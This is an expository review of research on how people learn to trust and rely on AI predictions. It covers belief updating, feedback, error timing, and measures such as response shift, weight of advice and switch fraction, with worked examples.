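In Yin and colleagues' third experiment, people also relied too little on the model even when it had just got all 20 cases right. On average, they switched to its prediction in fewer than two thirds of the later cases where they disagreed with it. Unless they had good reason to think the model was wrong in the remaining cases, they should have switched nearly every time. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, likewise found that people checking facts online responded too little to an AI's predictions. They attribute this mainly to people overestimating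 the precision of their own information.

People can also rely too much on a poor AI. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* (2026) describes an experiment in which the researchers deliberately chose a model that was usually wrong on their questions. Participants with access to it answered 9% of the questions correctly, compared with 27% for people without AI. Paying participants with AI access for correct answers raised their accuracy only to 16%. Like the game-show participants who didn't know their advisor's accuracy, many of these people would have done better ignoring the AI.

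Some of this flatness is reasonable. People with little evidence about an AI should fall back on what they expect of AIs in general, and so treat good and poor ones more alike than their quality warrants. More experience should bring reliance closer to the justified level, but it doesn't always do so. Kahr's dissertation, *The Dynamics of Trust and Reliance in Human-AI Interactions* (2025), reports that early experiences can anchor people's behaviour, so they rely too much or too little on an AI for a while after its performance changes.

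## What people learn about the AI during training

By the end of training in the grade experiment, a participant had seen 30 predictions from one AI, each next to the true grade. Even a perfect record-keeper, who wrote down every miss and calculated the AI's RMSE, would have learned its quality only roughly, because the result depends on which 30 students happened to come up. If the AI's errors follow a normal distribution centred on zero, the standard error of an RMSE estimated from n cases is about

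RMSE / √(2n).

After 30 cases, the standard error of the RMSE is 0.37 for the good AI, whose RMSE is 2.9, and 0.53 for the poor one, whose RMSE is 4.1. The difference of 1.2 points is less than two standard errors, since the standard error of the difference is √(0.37² + 0.53²), or about 0.65. Someone who recorded how each AI did on 30 students would find the poor one more accurate about 3% of the time. With only ten students each, this would happen about 14% of the time.

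Participants had a harder job because they had to rely on memory and each saw just one AI, so they could compare its performance only with their own.

Participants can find it easier to compare the AI's accuracy with their own than to judge the AI alone, because both predict the same students. Some students are hard for anyone to predict, and a run of them raises everyone's errors. Suppose a participant misses five students by 2, 3, 5, 7 and 9 points, and the AI misses them by 1, 2, 4, 6 and 8. The AI's errors vary too much to give a precise estimate of its typical error, but it was closer every time. A participant can count in their head how often the AI was closer. The comparison is also more useful in testing, where the best weight on the AI depends on the participant's accuracy as well as the AI's.

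The advantage shrinks if the participant and the AI make their errors on different students. If their errors are independent and normally distributed, an AI with an RMSE of 2.9 comes closer than a person with an RMSE of 4 on about 60% of students, or 18 out of 30. An AI only as accurate as the person would have an almost one in five chance of coming closer on at least 18. An AI twice as accurate as the person would come closer on about 21, which an equally accurate AI would be much less likely to do.

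### How far a belief should move

When predictions are simply right or wrong, the Beta-Bernoulli rule gives the belief that a perfect learner should reach. Let p be the starting belief that the AI will be right, and let S be the number of observations that this belief is worth. After c correct predictions and f wrong ones, the belief should be

(S × p + c) / (S + c + f).

Suppose a participant expects the AI to be right 70% of the time, and is as confident in this as if they had seen ten predictions, seven of them right. The AI then gets 15 out of 30 predictions right in training. The participant's estimate should fall to (7 + 15) / (10 + 30), or 55%. Someone who moves half as far after each outcome ends at 62.5%.

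Because predicted grades can miss by different amounts, a participant might count any prediction within 2 points as right. If the errors are normally distributed, the good AI would then be right about 15 times out of 30 and the poor AI about 11 times. Perfect learners whose trust started at 70% would end at 55% with the good AI and 45% with the poor one, while people whose trust moved half as far would end at 62.5% and 57.5%. Slow learning halves the difference in trust between the two groups, which makes a difference in reliance harder to detect.

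A final belief of 62.5% can come from slow learning or from a firm starting belief. Someone who followed the rule exactly would also end at 62.5% if their initial 70% were worth 50 observations instead of ten. To tell the two apart, a researcher has to measure how firm the starting belief was.

Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, measured how firmly people held their beliefs about the AI's accuracy by asking what they would believe if its next answer were correct and what they would believe if it were wrong. Someone who thinks the AI is right 70% of the time, and would raise that to 73% after a correct answer or lower it to 64% after a wrong one, is treating their estimate as if it were based on about ten observations.

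The 240 participants, all adults in the United States, used one simulated AI assistant for three tasks of ten trials each, in random order. The assistant was right 30% of the time about grammar, 60% about travel plans and 90% about pictures. On each trial, participants answered the question themselves or let the assistant answer. They then saw the correct answer and the assistant's answer, and estimated how likely the assistant was to be right next time.

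Beliefs moved in the right direction, but on average only about half as far as the rule prescribed (52%). The figure was 47% to 49% when Biswas and colleagues were less strict about which answers to the hypothetical questions they accepted. Because the benchmark depends on those answers, if people overestimate how much a single outcome would sway them, they will look slow to learn even when they are following the rule.

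Beliefs also carried over between tasks. People who finished one task with a belief 10 points higher started the next with a belief about 3 points higher, or 4 in a simpler analysis. This may be because some people are optimistic about AI throughout, although the main analysis gives each person their own baseline. The random task order provides firmer evidence. In an analysis that left out these earlier beliefs, people who had just seen the AI do well on one task expected more of it on the next.

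Biswas and colleagues treat a complete reset between tasks as the rational response. That seems too strict, since a system that is good at one task may well be good at another. Still, carryover means that participants begin training with expectations from AIs they have used elsewhere. People who generally trusted automation started with higher beliefs about the AI, by about 8 points for each point on a five-point trust scale. Random assignment should balance these expectations between groups of reasonable size, but it doesn't remove them, and 30 trials may not be enough to override them.

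People who thought the AI was more likely to be right let it answer more often. Among people who were equally confident in the AI, those who were more confident in themselves let it answer less often.

### Reports that do not move

An average of half the prescribed step could mean that everyone moves half as far as they should, or that people often don't move at all. The same three researchers reanalysed their data in *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) and found that 67.3% of belief reports were identical to the previous one, and about another 9% moved by less than 5 points. Among the reports that changed, the average step was about 95% of the prescribed one.

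The last figure covers only reports that changed, and leaving out the zeros raises the average, so it does not show that people learn almost perfectly when they pay attention. A person whose report did not change may still have learned something. In the earlier example, a correct first answer should raise the belief from 70% to only 72.7%, and someone who thinks in multiples of ten would still report 70%.

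But rounding alone cannot explain the shortfall. Someone who learned at the full rate but rounded their reports would leave the slider in place for a few trials and then make a large jump to catch up. Averaged over all trials, their steps would be close to the prescribed size, and their jumps would be well above it. The participants' reports did not catch up in this way, so many people probably learned too little or stopped bothering to move the slider.

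People were more likely to change their report when the outcome surprised them. They also changed it more often in the first three trials of a task (about 37% of the time) than in later trials (around 30%). Some people never changed their report in any of the 30 trials, even though they saw outcomes about as surprising as everyone else did. Their beliefs stayed about 30 points away from the AI's actual accuracy. Other participants started about as far off but were 21 points away by the end of a task.

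### Learning with and without the right answers

All of these participants saw the correct answers. Jones and colleagues ran four experiments in which people didn't. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and got about half of them right. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, usually a large language model, and could change their answers. On the first four, the adviser argued for the correct answer always, half the time or never. On the fifth, it always argued against the participant's answer.

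The table gives the share of participants who adopted the adviser's answer to the fifth question.

| Experiment and adviser | Feedback | Always right before | Half right before | Never right before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: AI conversation | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: AI conversation | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: AI conversation | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3: AI conversation | No | 38% | – | 48% |
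| 3: one-line AI hint | Yes | 25% | – | 6% |
| 3: one-line AI hint | No | 19% | – | 16% |
| 4: AI conversation | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4: human conversation | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

In the first two experiments, with 123 and 128 students, participants had little confidence in their answer to the fifth question. With feedback, they followed the always-right assistant much more than the never-right one. Without feedback, the assistant's record made no difference. The students in these separate experiments might have differed in other ways, but the pattern was the same in the third experiment, which randomly assigned 420 students to get feedback or not. Without feedback, students followed the never-right assistant slightly more, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

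The third experiment was also a harder test, because the fifth question was the one participants had answered correctly with the most confidence. Among those whose assistant had been right on all four earlier questions, two thirds gave up their correct answer after the assistant's wrong advice. Learning that the assistant was reliable had made them more likely to follow its mistakes.

A bare hint persuaded people much less than a conversation did, but feedback made people sensitive to the track record of both. People may therefore learn about a conversational assistant much as they learn about an AI that only supplies a number, which makes these results more relevant to the grade task.

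The fourth experiment recruited adults online, gave some of them a human adviser, and gave all of them feedback. A perfect record helped the AI a great deal but hardly helped the human advisers. This may be because the human advisers often argued badly even for correct answers, which undermined the credit their record should have earned them.

In that experiment, 83% of people adopted the AI's answer the first time it disagreed with them, before it had any track record. Jones and colleagues conclude that people start with high trust in AI and lose it when they see errors. This fits the earlier suggestion that differences between the good-AI and poor-AI groups may mostly reflect lost trust in the poor AI. But trust can probably grow too. The AI's early claims were mostly true, which made them easier to defend. In a comparison that balanced true and false claims, a perfect record raised the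 AI's success rate from 74% to 90%.

In the first experiment, 61% of people followed an assistant that had just been wrong four times in a row. This need not be alarming, because four outcomes are limited evidence. They would lower the belief in the earlier example from 70% to 50%, and people who are close to guessing lose little by following an adviser they expect to be right half the time.

The results without feedback are more worrying. On the first four questions, people often resisted bad arguments. When the assistant disagreed with them, they adopted its answer 83% of the time if it was always right and 53% of the time if it was always wrong. They also rated the always-right assistant as making fewer errors. But on the fifth question, they followed both assistants equally. They seem to have noticed some of the errors without becoming more sceptical of the assistant that made them.

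People can sometimes judge an adviser without feedback when the advice is a number. Jones and colleagues cite Yaniv and Kleinberger's work on historical dates, where people would have recognized an adviser as unreliable if it dated the signing of the US Constitution to 1450. They might likewise recognize an unreliable AI if it predicted a grade of 3 for a diligent student.

### Learning where one needs help

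Feedback during training also teaches participants about themselves. Liang, Sloane and colleagues (2022) studied this in *Adapting to the algorithm* by asking people to judge whether a cloud of dots was drifting left or right. People were right about 95% of the time on easy displays but barely better than chance on hard ones. An algorithm was right 70% of the time on both, and the researchers told participants this. The best policy was therefore to ignore the algorithm on easy displays and follow it on hard ones.

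In one experiment, 162 students could request the algorithm's answer but had to wait one second for it. Half had trained only on easy displays, and the others had also trained on hard ones. Both groups requested help on 8% of easy displays. On hard displays, the students who had trained on them requested help 40% of the time, compared with 30% for the other group. The extra training showed students how bad they were at the task, which was enough to increase their use of the algorithm on the hard displays, where they needed it, even though the training did not make them any better at the task.

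Even so, they requested help on fewer than half of the hard displays, when they should have requested it on all of them. Liang and colleagues suggest that some students wanted to practise and kept the algorithm as a fallback.

Summaries of students' own scores after each block of 80 trials had no clear overall effect on requests. Among students who had trained only on easy displays, the summaries reduced requests from 24% to 15%, perhaps because these students used them to follow their own progress rather than to compare themselves with the algorithm.

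In a further experiment with 65 students, the researchers therefore showed each student the algorithm's score next to their own. They also told half the students that relying on the algorithm for the hard displays would get 70% of them right. These students requested help on 56% of hard displays and the others on 47%, a difference that was not significant with so few people. Both groups requested help more often on hard displays as the experiment went on. Everyone saw the side-by-side scores, so the experiment can't show how much seeing them helped.

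In the grade experiment, participants did not get measurably better at predicting grades during training, but they could still have learned how inaccurate their predictions were. Two groups with the same AI might then rely on it differently because one group saw students whose grades were harder to predict and lost more confidence in their own predictions. Experimenters can prevent this by showing every group the same students during training.

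### Early and late errors

Under the Beta-Bernoulli rule, only the number of errors matters, not when they occur. People may weigh errors differently depending on their timing, but researchers disagree about how. Kahr's work suggests that early experiences can anchor later reliance. In studies of robots, some researchers found that late failures damaged trust more, while others found that severe early failures did.

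*How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification* (Freel, Pias and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 364 people saw 14 images that an AI had classified. The AI made either no mistakes or one false alarm, which came on the first image, on the last or at a random point. Half of the participants imagined they were screening for military threats, and the rest imagined protecting children on social media. Afterwards, all participants rated their trust in the AI from 1 to 5.

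Trust was slightly higher on average when the mistake came first (3.11) than when it came last (3.01). It was lowest, at 2.72, when a serious mistake came last. In the military setting, a serious final mistake reduced trust by about 0.85 points compared with no mistake, while in the social media setting the drop was smaller and not significant.

This evidence about timing is limited. The most direct test compares the same serious mistake at the beginning and at the end, and Freel and colleagues do not list that comparison among the significant differences for the military setting. People also gave their ratings right after the last image, when a final mistake was still fresh, so its effect might have faded within a few more trials. The researchers measured only ratings, so the results don't show whether people would have relied on the AI any less.

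### Learning which predictions to trust

So far, participants have had to learn a single figure for the AI's quality. Many AIs also report their confidence in each prediction, and people who learn to interpret it can choose when to follow the AI. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 people watched moving dots for one second, then saw which colour an AI picked as the most common and how confident it was. They judged whether the AI was right and immediately learned the answer. The colours were equally common, so only the AI's stated confidence could help participants judge its predictions.

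The AI was right half the time in all four groups, but its confidence meant different things across them. The table shows how often participants judged the AI correctly.

| AI's stated confidence | First 10 trials | Last 10 of 50 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Centred correctly | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

People learned to correct for an AI that was too confident or not confident enough, but many failed to do so when its confidence scale was reversed. In that group, 44% of people were still right no more than 60% of the time in the last 20 trials, compared with under 15% in each of the other groups.

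Li and Steyvers describe this learning with a simple model. If the AI states confidence c, the participant believes that it is right with probability v, where

log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c / (1 − c)).

The number b is the participant's general trust in the AI, and w is how much they respond to its stated confidence. If b is 0 and w is 1, they take the confidence at face value. After each trial, both numbers change in proportion to the difference between the outcome (1 if the AI was right, 0 if it was wrong) and v. The fitted values imply that, at the start, people thought an AI reporting 50% confidence was right about 65% of the time. By the end, b had fallen enough in the group with the overconfident AI to lower that estimate to about 13%.

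General trust in the overconfident AI changed faster after errors, but general trust in the underconfident AI changed faster after correct answers. People seem to have learned most from the outcomes that were most informative about the AI. This makes it less likely that people simply react more strongly to a machine's errors than to its correct answers, at least in a task where they have no answer of their own to defend.

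Participants also learned much faster than anyone could expect in the grade task. The confidence scores separated right from wrong answers so well that a perfect judge would have been correct 97% of the time. The AI in the grade experiment reported no confidence, so participants had to decide when to follow it based on the student's details and, in some branches, an explanation.

### Choosing a training phase

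Participants need more than 30 trials to tell an AI with an RMSE of 2.9 from one with an RMSE of 4.1. Even with a perfect record of every error, it takes about 80 predictions from each AI to put the two three standard errors apart. Whether that is practical depends on the task. Li and Steyvers' participants typically finished 50 trials in nine minutes, while 60 trials of reading about students took about an hour. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) reports an experiment in which people spent 100 trials learning to classify images of cells, with feedback on every trial. They did not see the AI until afterwards, so this training taught them about their own skill and not about the AI's. If the task is slow, it may be better to use AIs that differ more in quality than to lengthen the session.

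Besides giving feedback after each trial, the experimenter could occasionally show a summary, such as "you missed by 3.4 points on average and the AI by 2.3", so that participants don't have to keep track of the errors themselves. Participants would then learn partly from a stated figure instead of from experience, so the experimenter should show the summary to only some of them and compare them with the rest.

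If the timing of errors matters, a single large miss on the last training trial could make a good AI look poor. Shuffling the order of the students separately for each participant prevents such a miss from affecting a whole group in the same way. To measure the effect of timing, researchers can instead place the largest misses early for some participants and late for others, then observe how long any difference in reliance lasts during testing.

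The experimenter should also ask participants directly how accurate they think the AI is, once before training and once at the end. Asking only twice avoids the long runs of identical reports that Biswas and colleagues found. Since the question might change how people use the AI, it would be safer to ask only a random half of the participants.

Researchers should compare participants' answers about the AI with the predictions each participant saw, because a sample of 30 cases can make an AI look better or worse than it is. Group averages can also hide large individual errors. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), the average estimate of the AI's accuracy was 68% among people who received extra information about it and 67% among those who didn't. But individual estimates were off by about 14 points in the informed group and 18 in the other. Although the informed group knew the AI better,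 its members generally moved towards the AI's recommendations in much the same way as the other participants.

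## Measuring how far the AI moved someone

In the earlier example, a participant predicted a grade of 8, saw the AI's prediction of 14 and settled on 11. Suppose the same participant predicts 12 for another student, sees 14 again and settles on 13.

| First response | AI's prediction | Final response | Gap | Response shift | Weight on the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 14 | 11 | 6 | 3 | 0.5 |
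| 12 | 14 | 13 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |

Judging by the response shift, the AI had three times as much influence on the first answer. Yet the participant went exactly halfway to the AI's prediction both times. A simple identity links the three quantities:

response shift = weight on the AI × gap.

Shifts can therefore be larger because people give the AI more weight, or because its predictions land further from their first responses.

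The identity holds only when people move towards the AI. Someone who goes from 8 to 5 after seeing 14 has a weight of −0.5, but their shift is 3, the same as if they had gone to 11. Moves away from the AI are rare. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, 98.1% of final answers were either the same as the first answer or closer to the AI's recommendation.

### Did the good AI get more weight?

Shafti and colleagues took the larger shifts with the good AI as a sign of greater trust. They do not report the gaps, so readers cannot tell whether they were right.

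The gaps could have differed in either direction. If a participant's errors are unrelated to the AI's, the typical (root-mean-square) gap between their predictions is √(h² + a²), where h is the participant's RMSE and a is the AI's. Shafti and colleagues describe the poor AI as at best about as accurate as most participants, so suppose the participants had an RMSE of 4. The typical gap would then be 4.9 points with the good AI and 5.7 with the poor one. Participants with the poor AI would have started farther from its predictions, so if they still moved less, they must have given it less weight, and the difference in shifts would understate the difference in reliance.

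But the poor AI may have tended to mispredict the same students as the participants, and in the same direction. If its errors correlated 0.8 with theirs, and the good AI's errors correlated 0.5, the typical gap between the AI's prediction and the participant's would be 2.6 points for the poor AI and 3.6 for the good one. Participants who gave both AIs the same weight would then shift about 40% further with the good one.

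Shafti and colleagues could settle this with the responses they recorded, by comparing people who faced similar gaps between their first response and the AI's prediction. For example, they could take all the trials with a gap of three to five points and check whether people with the good AI moved further. If they did, and the same was true for smaller and larger gaps, people gave the good AI more weight. If the difference disappeared, it came from where the two AIs' predictions fell. The gap also complicates the link between shifts and first errors, since people with larger first errors tend to start further from an accurate AI's predictions.

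### When the plain shift is enough

The response shift takes one subtraction and can be calculated on every trial, even when the AI's prediction matches the first response. It also measures the AI's influence in the units of the task. In the sepsis experiment with 86 doctors, the AI's suggestion moved the fluid dose by 90 millilitres an hour, which is the figure that matters to a patient. A doctor could give an AI a weight of 0.9 and still hardly change any treatments if the AI nearly always suggested what the doctor had already chosen.

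Shifts are also a reasonable way to compare explanations of the same AI's predictions, which was Shafti and colleagues' main purpose. Participants give their first response before seeing the explanation, so the gaps should be similar in every group, apart from chance differences and any effect of the training phase. The gaps need not be similar when the groups have different AIs.

### One weight per trial

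The most direct way to account for the gap is to divide by it:

weight = (final response − first response) / (AI's prediction − first response).

Psychologists call this the weight of advice. According to *Advice taking when the stakes are high* (2025), it is the most common measure of advice taking in judge-advisor studies, where answers are numbers.

The formula divides by zero if the AI's prediction equals the first response, and if the gap between them is small, trivial changes produce extreme weights. Suppose people sometimes change their answer by a point on second thoughts, whatever the AI predicts. That change shifts the weight by 0.17 when the gap is 6, but by 1 when the gap is 1, which is the difference between ignoring the AI and adopting its answer. If participants have an RMSE of 4 and their errors are unrelated to the good AI's, its prediction will be within a point of their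 first response for about one student in six, so about five of a participant's 30 weights could be mostly noise.

Many researchers truncate the weights, recording negative weights as 0 and weights above 1 as 1. In *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*, Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt (2015) did this and noted that fewer than 5% of weights usually fall outside the range from 0 to 1. Truncation stops a single extreme weight from dominating an average, but it introduces a bias.

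For example, suppose someone ignores the AI, but their final response is a point above their first half the time and a point below it the other half. When the AI's prediction is one point above their first response, their weights are 1 and −1, which correctly average 0. Truncation changes the −1 to 0, which raises the average to 0.5. Now suppose someone else adopts the AI's answer, with the same variation of a point up or down. Their weights are 2 and 0, which truncation changes to 1 and 0, so they also average 0.5 even though they followed the AI completely.

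Researchers can instead drop trials with small gaps. This removes the noisiest weights, but it also removes the trials in which the person and the AI nearly agree, which may be most trials when the user is skilled and the AI is good.

### One weight for many trials

A researcher can also use regression to fit a single weight to many trials. The fitted weight is the value of w that brings

first response + w × gap

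as close as possible to the final responses, measured by squared error. Here the gap keeps its sign, so it is negative when the AI's prediction is below the first response. The solution is an average of the per-trial weights in which each trial counts in proportion to its squared gap:

w = Σ(gap² × per-trial weight) / Σ gap².

Trials with tiny gaps hardly affect the fitted weight, so there is no need to drop them or truncate their weights. But a trial with a gap of 10 counts 25 times as much as one with a gap of 2. If a participant ignores the AI on one trial with a gap of 2 and closes 80% of the gap on another with a gap of 10, the average per-trial weight is 0.4 and the fitted weight is 0.77.

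In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, Liu and Sinchaisri (2026) found a difference almost this large in real data. For a university course assignment, 69 participants played city managers and forecast figures such as the number of applications to a grant programme. After each first forecast, they saw a recommendation and could revise. The researchers had set the recommendations in advance but presented them as coming from the city's own "enterprise AI", a personal AI assistant or a human expert. Participants saw each source on its own in two rounds.

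| Source of the recommendation | Fitted weight (95% interval) | Average per-trial weight |
|---|---|---|
| Enterprise AI | 0.65 (0.42 to 0.79) | 0.38 |
| Personal AI | 0.55 (0.36 to 0.70) | 0.41 |
| Human expert | 0.55 (0.37 to 0.71) | 0.44 |

The two figures for the enterprise AI come from the same 138 forecasts. The average per-trial weight stayed at 0.38 or 0.39 whether or not the researchers truncated the weights, and whether they dropped gaps below 1, 5 or 10 on a scale that ran to 1,000, so unstable ratios don't explain the difference between the two figures. Participants must have closed a larger share of the large gaps than of the small ones. This could be a general habit, or a few people with very inaccurate first forecasts may have adopted the AI's figure and dominated the fit. The fitted weight depends noticeably on a few people, since it rose to 0.70 when the researchers added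 five participants they had left out of the main analysis.

The choice of measure reverses the order of the sources. The enterprise AI has the highest fitted weight but the lowest average per-trial weight. Neither ranking is good evidence of which source people prefer to follow, because the differences between the per-trial averages were not significant and each source came with different forecasting tasks in a fixed order.

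The average per-trial weight describes what people do on a typical trial. The fitted weight is better for predicting how far they will move in total, because most of the movement happens on trials with large gaps. It makes sense to report both and to decide, before seeing the data, which one will test the main hypothesis.

Regression can also estimate the influence of several sources at once. When participants saw both AIs' recommendations together, Liu and Sinchaisri estimated weights of 0.37 on the enterprise AI, 0.28 on the personal AI and 0.35 on the participant's own first forecast. A single ratio could not separate the influence of the two AIs.

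Rebholz, Biella and Hutter (2024), in *Mixed-effects regression weights for advice taking and related phenomena of information sampling*, let the fitted weight vary between people and between tasks. They do this with a mixed-effects model, the kind that Barr and colleagues recommend. For the grade experiment, it would give

final response = first response + weight × gap + error,

where

weight = baseline + participant's tendency + student's effect + effect of having the good AI.

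The last term answers the question that the shifts leave open, namely whether people gave the good AI more weight.

Rebholz and colleagues applied the method to data from one of the algorithm appreciation experiments. The poster Rebholz (2023) reports that lay people again gave more weight to an algorithm's advice than to a person's. Experts gave less weight to advice in general and did not distinguish between the two sources.

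### How the gap affects the weight

The simplest regression assumes that a person gives the AI the same weight whatever the gap between its prediction and their own estimate. Schultze and colleagues tested whether people do this with human advice. In the first of their six experiments, 27 students estimated the distances between European capitals and then saw an estimate that supposedly came from a highly ranked earlier participant. A computer had produced it by raising or lowering the student's own estimate by between 5% and 75%. This let the experimenters vary the gap without changing the adviser's apparent skill, which is impossible when the advice comes from a real person or a trained model.

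When the advice was closest to their own estimate, students ignored it about 80% of the time. As the gap grew, the average weight they gave the advice rose steeply and then declined slowly, but the response shift kept rising across the whole range. A second experiment, in which 31 students estimated the calories in foods, produced the same pattern. *The Effect of Distance and External Cues on Advice Taking* also reports that shifts rise steadily with distance while weights follow a curve, and recommends using several measures for this reason.

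Dividing by the gap doesn't entirely remove its influence. If one AI's predictions are often very close to people's first responses, people may ignore it on those trials because they see no need to change. That would lower its average weight even if they trust it as much as another AI. A comparison of two AIs should therefore include the gap in the regression or compare trials with similar gaps.

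*Learning from an Unknown DGP* reports a much larger experiment with an AI adviser. For each of 160 photographs, 377 people stated the probability that the person shown was over 21. They then saw whether an AI rated the person as more likely to be over or under 21, and could revise their answer. Participants didn't learn the true ages. Excluding a few rounds that ran out of time left 60,252 before-and-after pairs of beliefs.

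People changed their beliefs most when the AI contradicted a firm one. Among those who had put the probability of "over 21" at 10% or less, the average rose from 2.5% to 31.8% when the AI predicted "over 21". Among those who had put it at 90% or more, the average fell from 97.6% to 77.6% when the AI predicted "under 21". Beliefs within ten points of 50% changed by only about 8 points when the AI contradicted them, and firm beliefs changed by less than 1 point when it confirmed them. Overall, people left 78.6% of their beliefs unchanged.

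A perfect reasoner would have done almost the reverse. The AI predicted "over 21" for about 83% of the people who were over 21 and 30% of those who were under. When the AI predicted "over 21", someone who knew these rates and treated the AI's errors as unrelated to their own should have raised their confidence in that answer from 2.5% to only 6.6%, but from 45% to 69%. A firm belief should rest on strong evidence, which one recommendation from a fallible AI can't outweigh.

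People who give the AI's prediction a constant weight still move further when it contradicts them strongly, because they start further away from it, so larger moves don't necessarily mean greater trust. In the model that fitted the pooled data best, people treat "over 21" as meaning a probability of at least 68%. If their own belief is lower, they close 41% of the distance to 68%, and if it is already higher, they don't change it. This model predicts a move of about 27 points from a belief of 2.5% and about 9 points from a belief of 45%, close to the 29 and 8 points in the data. Some people may also have reconsidered a hasty first answer, since the typical first answer took only 4 seconds.

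Any average can hide how people reach their answers. An average weight of 0.4 could mean that everyone moves 40% of the way to the AI's answer, or that people adopt it on 40% of trials and ignore it on the rest. Himmelstein (2022) reanalysed three sets of advice-taking data, including those of Schultze and colleagues and Logg and colleagues, and found that the per-trial weights in each had three peaks. Some people mostly chose between the two answers, while others tended to average them. In Logg and colleagues' data, the preference for algorithms came from whether people adopted the advice outright, not from how they averaged it with their own answer. Researchers should therefore show the distribution of weights, or at least how often people kept their first response and how often they adopted the AI's.

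### Yes-or-no answers

For yes-or-no questions, the usual measure is the switch fraction, the share of disagreements in which the person switches to the AI's answer. If a participant and the AI disagree on 12 of 30 cases and the participant switches on 5, the switch fraction is 5/12, or 0.42. The other 18 cases are excluded because the participant already agreed with the AI and so could not switch to its answer. Including them would be misleading, because the participant's final answers match the AI's in 23 of 30 cases, or 77%, but 18 of those answers already matched before the participant saw the AI's.

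The switch fraction is a special case of the weight on the AI. If "no" is coded as 0 and "yes" as 1, every disagreement has a gap of 1, and the weight is 1 if the person switches and 0 if they don't. All disagreements then count equally in the regression, so the average per-trial weight equals the fitted weight, and the discrepancy that Liu and Sinchaisri found cannot arise.

However, the switch fraction misses changes in belief that don't cross 50%. Someone who moves from 2.5% to 31.8% still thinks the person in the photograph is probably under 21. If participants had given only yes-or-no answers, the largest average movement in that experiment would not have counted as a switch. But someone who moved from 49% to 51% would count as switching completely.

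In *Toward a Human-Centered Metric for Evaluating Trust in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Esposito, Desolda and Lanzilotti propose a different measure, the probability of a decision after seeing the AI's answer minus its probability before. In their invented example, physicians diagnose pneumonia in 4 of 10 X-rays on their own and in 9 of 10 after seeing the AI's answers, which gives a score of 0.5. However, opposite changes cancel out when the score comes from totals like these, a problem that counting switches case by case avoids. If the physicians reversed two positive diagnoses and two negative ones after seeing the AI's answers, the total would still be 4 and the score would be 0.

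### From reliance to trust

Even a well-measured weight reveals trust only in comparison with people's confidence in themselves. If people combine the two predictions in the best way, and consider the errors unrelated, their weight w implies a belief about how the AI's typical error, a, compares with their own, h:

a / h = √((1 − w) / w).

A weight of 0.5 means that someone considers the AI as accurate as they are. It doesn't show how accurate they think the AI is, because they might think that both miss by 2 points or that both miss by 6.

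The formula's result also depends heavily on how the weight is measured. The enterprise AI's fitted weight of 0.65 implies that participants expected its errors to be about 27% smaller than their own, while its average per-trial weight of 0.38 implies that they expected its errors to be about 28% larger. Liu and Sinchaisri, who convert weights into perceived precision in a similar way, warn that the conversion is valid only if people combine forecasts as the model assumes. Egocentric discounting is one reason to doubt that they do, since people may stick to their own answer even when they think the AI's is better.

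The face experiment suggests that weights reflect trust to some extent. At the end, participants estimated how often the AI had been right and rated their confidence in their own first answers from 0 to 100. People who thought the AI was 10 percentage points more accurate gave it about 0.03 more weight, and those who were 10 points more confident in themselves gave it about 0.03 less. These differences are modest compared with the average weight of 0.34, so two people with the same opinion of the AI could easily give it quite different weights.

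An AI can also influence people without changing their answers. In a study by Schultze and colleagues, students rated their confidence before and after seeing advice. Advice close to their own estimate made them more confident, although they usually kept the estimate unchanged. When the estimate doesn't change, the response shift and the weight on the AI would both be zero. Researchers have to ask for confidence with both the first and final responses to detect this influence.

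Researchers need a questionnaire if they want to claim that people trust one AI more than another, particularly if the groups might differ in self-confidence or if people have reasons to follow the AI that are unrelated to its accuracy, such as saving effort. They don't need one if they only want to know whether an AI changes or improves decisions. In the grade task, participants should estimate both their own typical error and the AI's, because together these estimates can be compared directly with the weight. Broader questions, such as whether people would want to use the AI again, measure parts of trust that the weight can't.

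Asking about trust separately lets researchers test its link with reliance instead of assuming it. Esposito and colleagues plan to do this by comparing their measure with existing trust questionnaires. Schreiner, Quevedo Pütter and Rebholz (2024), in *Time for an Update*, ran a similar test with scientific evidence instead of AI. They asked 297 people how likely 20 psychological hypotheses were to be true, before and after showing them the results of invented studies. Using regression weights, they found that people who scored higher on a five-question scale of trust in psychological science updated their beliefs more. But participants filled in the scale at the end, so seeing the evidence and responding to it may have affected their scores. In the grade task, asking at the end of training would avoid this, because nobody has revised an answer yet.

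## How reliance turns into smaller or larger final errors

How relying on an AI affects a participant's accuracy depends on how large the AI's errors are and whether they are in the same direction as the participant's own. A participant can therefore follow the AI closely and become less accurate, or follow it only a little and become much more accurate.

Suppose again that the true grade is 13, the participant's first response is 8 and the AI predicts 14. The participant's error is −5 and the AI's is +1. With a weight of 0.5 on the AI, the final response is 11 and its error is −2, which is half of −5 plus half of +1. For any weight w,

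final error = (1 − w) × first error + w × AI's error.

Because the errors are signed, errors in opposite directions partly cancel. If the AI had predicted 10, its error would have been −3, and the same participant would have ended at 9 with an error of −4. Moving towards the AI would still have helped, only because the AI was closer to the truth than the participant was.

### From one case to many

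Let h be the RMSE of the participant's first responses, a the AI's RMSE, and r the correlation between their errors. Squaring the final error and averaging over many cases gives

mean squared final error = (1 − w)²h² + w²a² + 2w(1 − w)rha.

The last term is the cost of shared mistakes. It is zero if the errors are unrelated and grows as the participant and the AI increasingly miss the same students in the same direction. (If either of them tends to guess too high or too low, r should be the average product of the two errors divided by ha, so that a shared tendency also counts as overlap.)

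This is a U-shaped function of w. It equals h² when the participant ignores the AI (w = 0) and a² when they adopt its answer (w = 1). Its slope is zero at the best weight introduced earlier, (h² − rha) / (h² + a² − 2rha).

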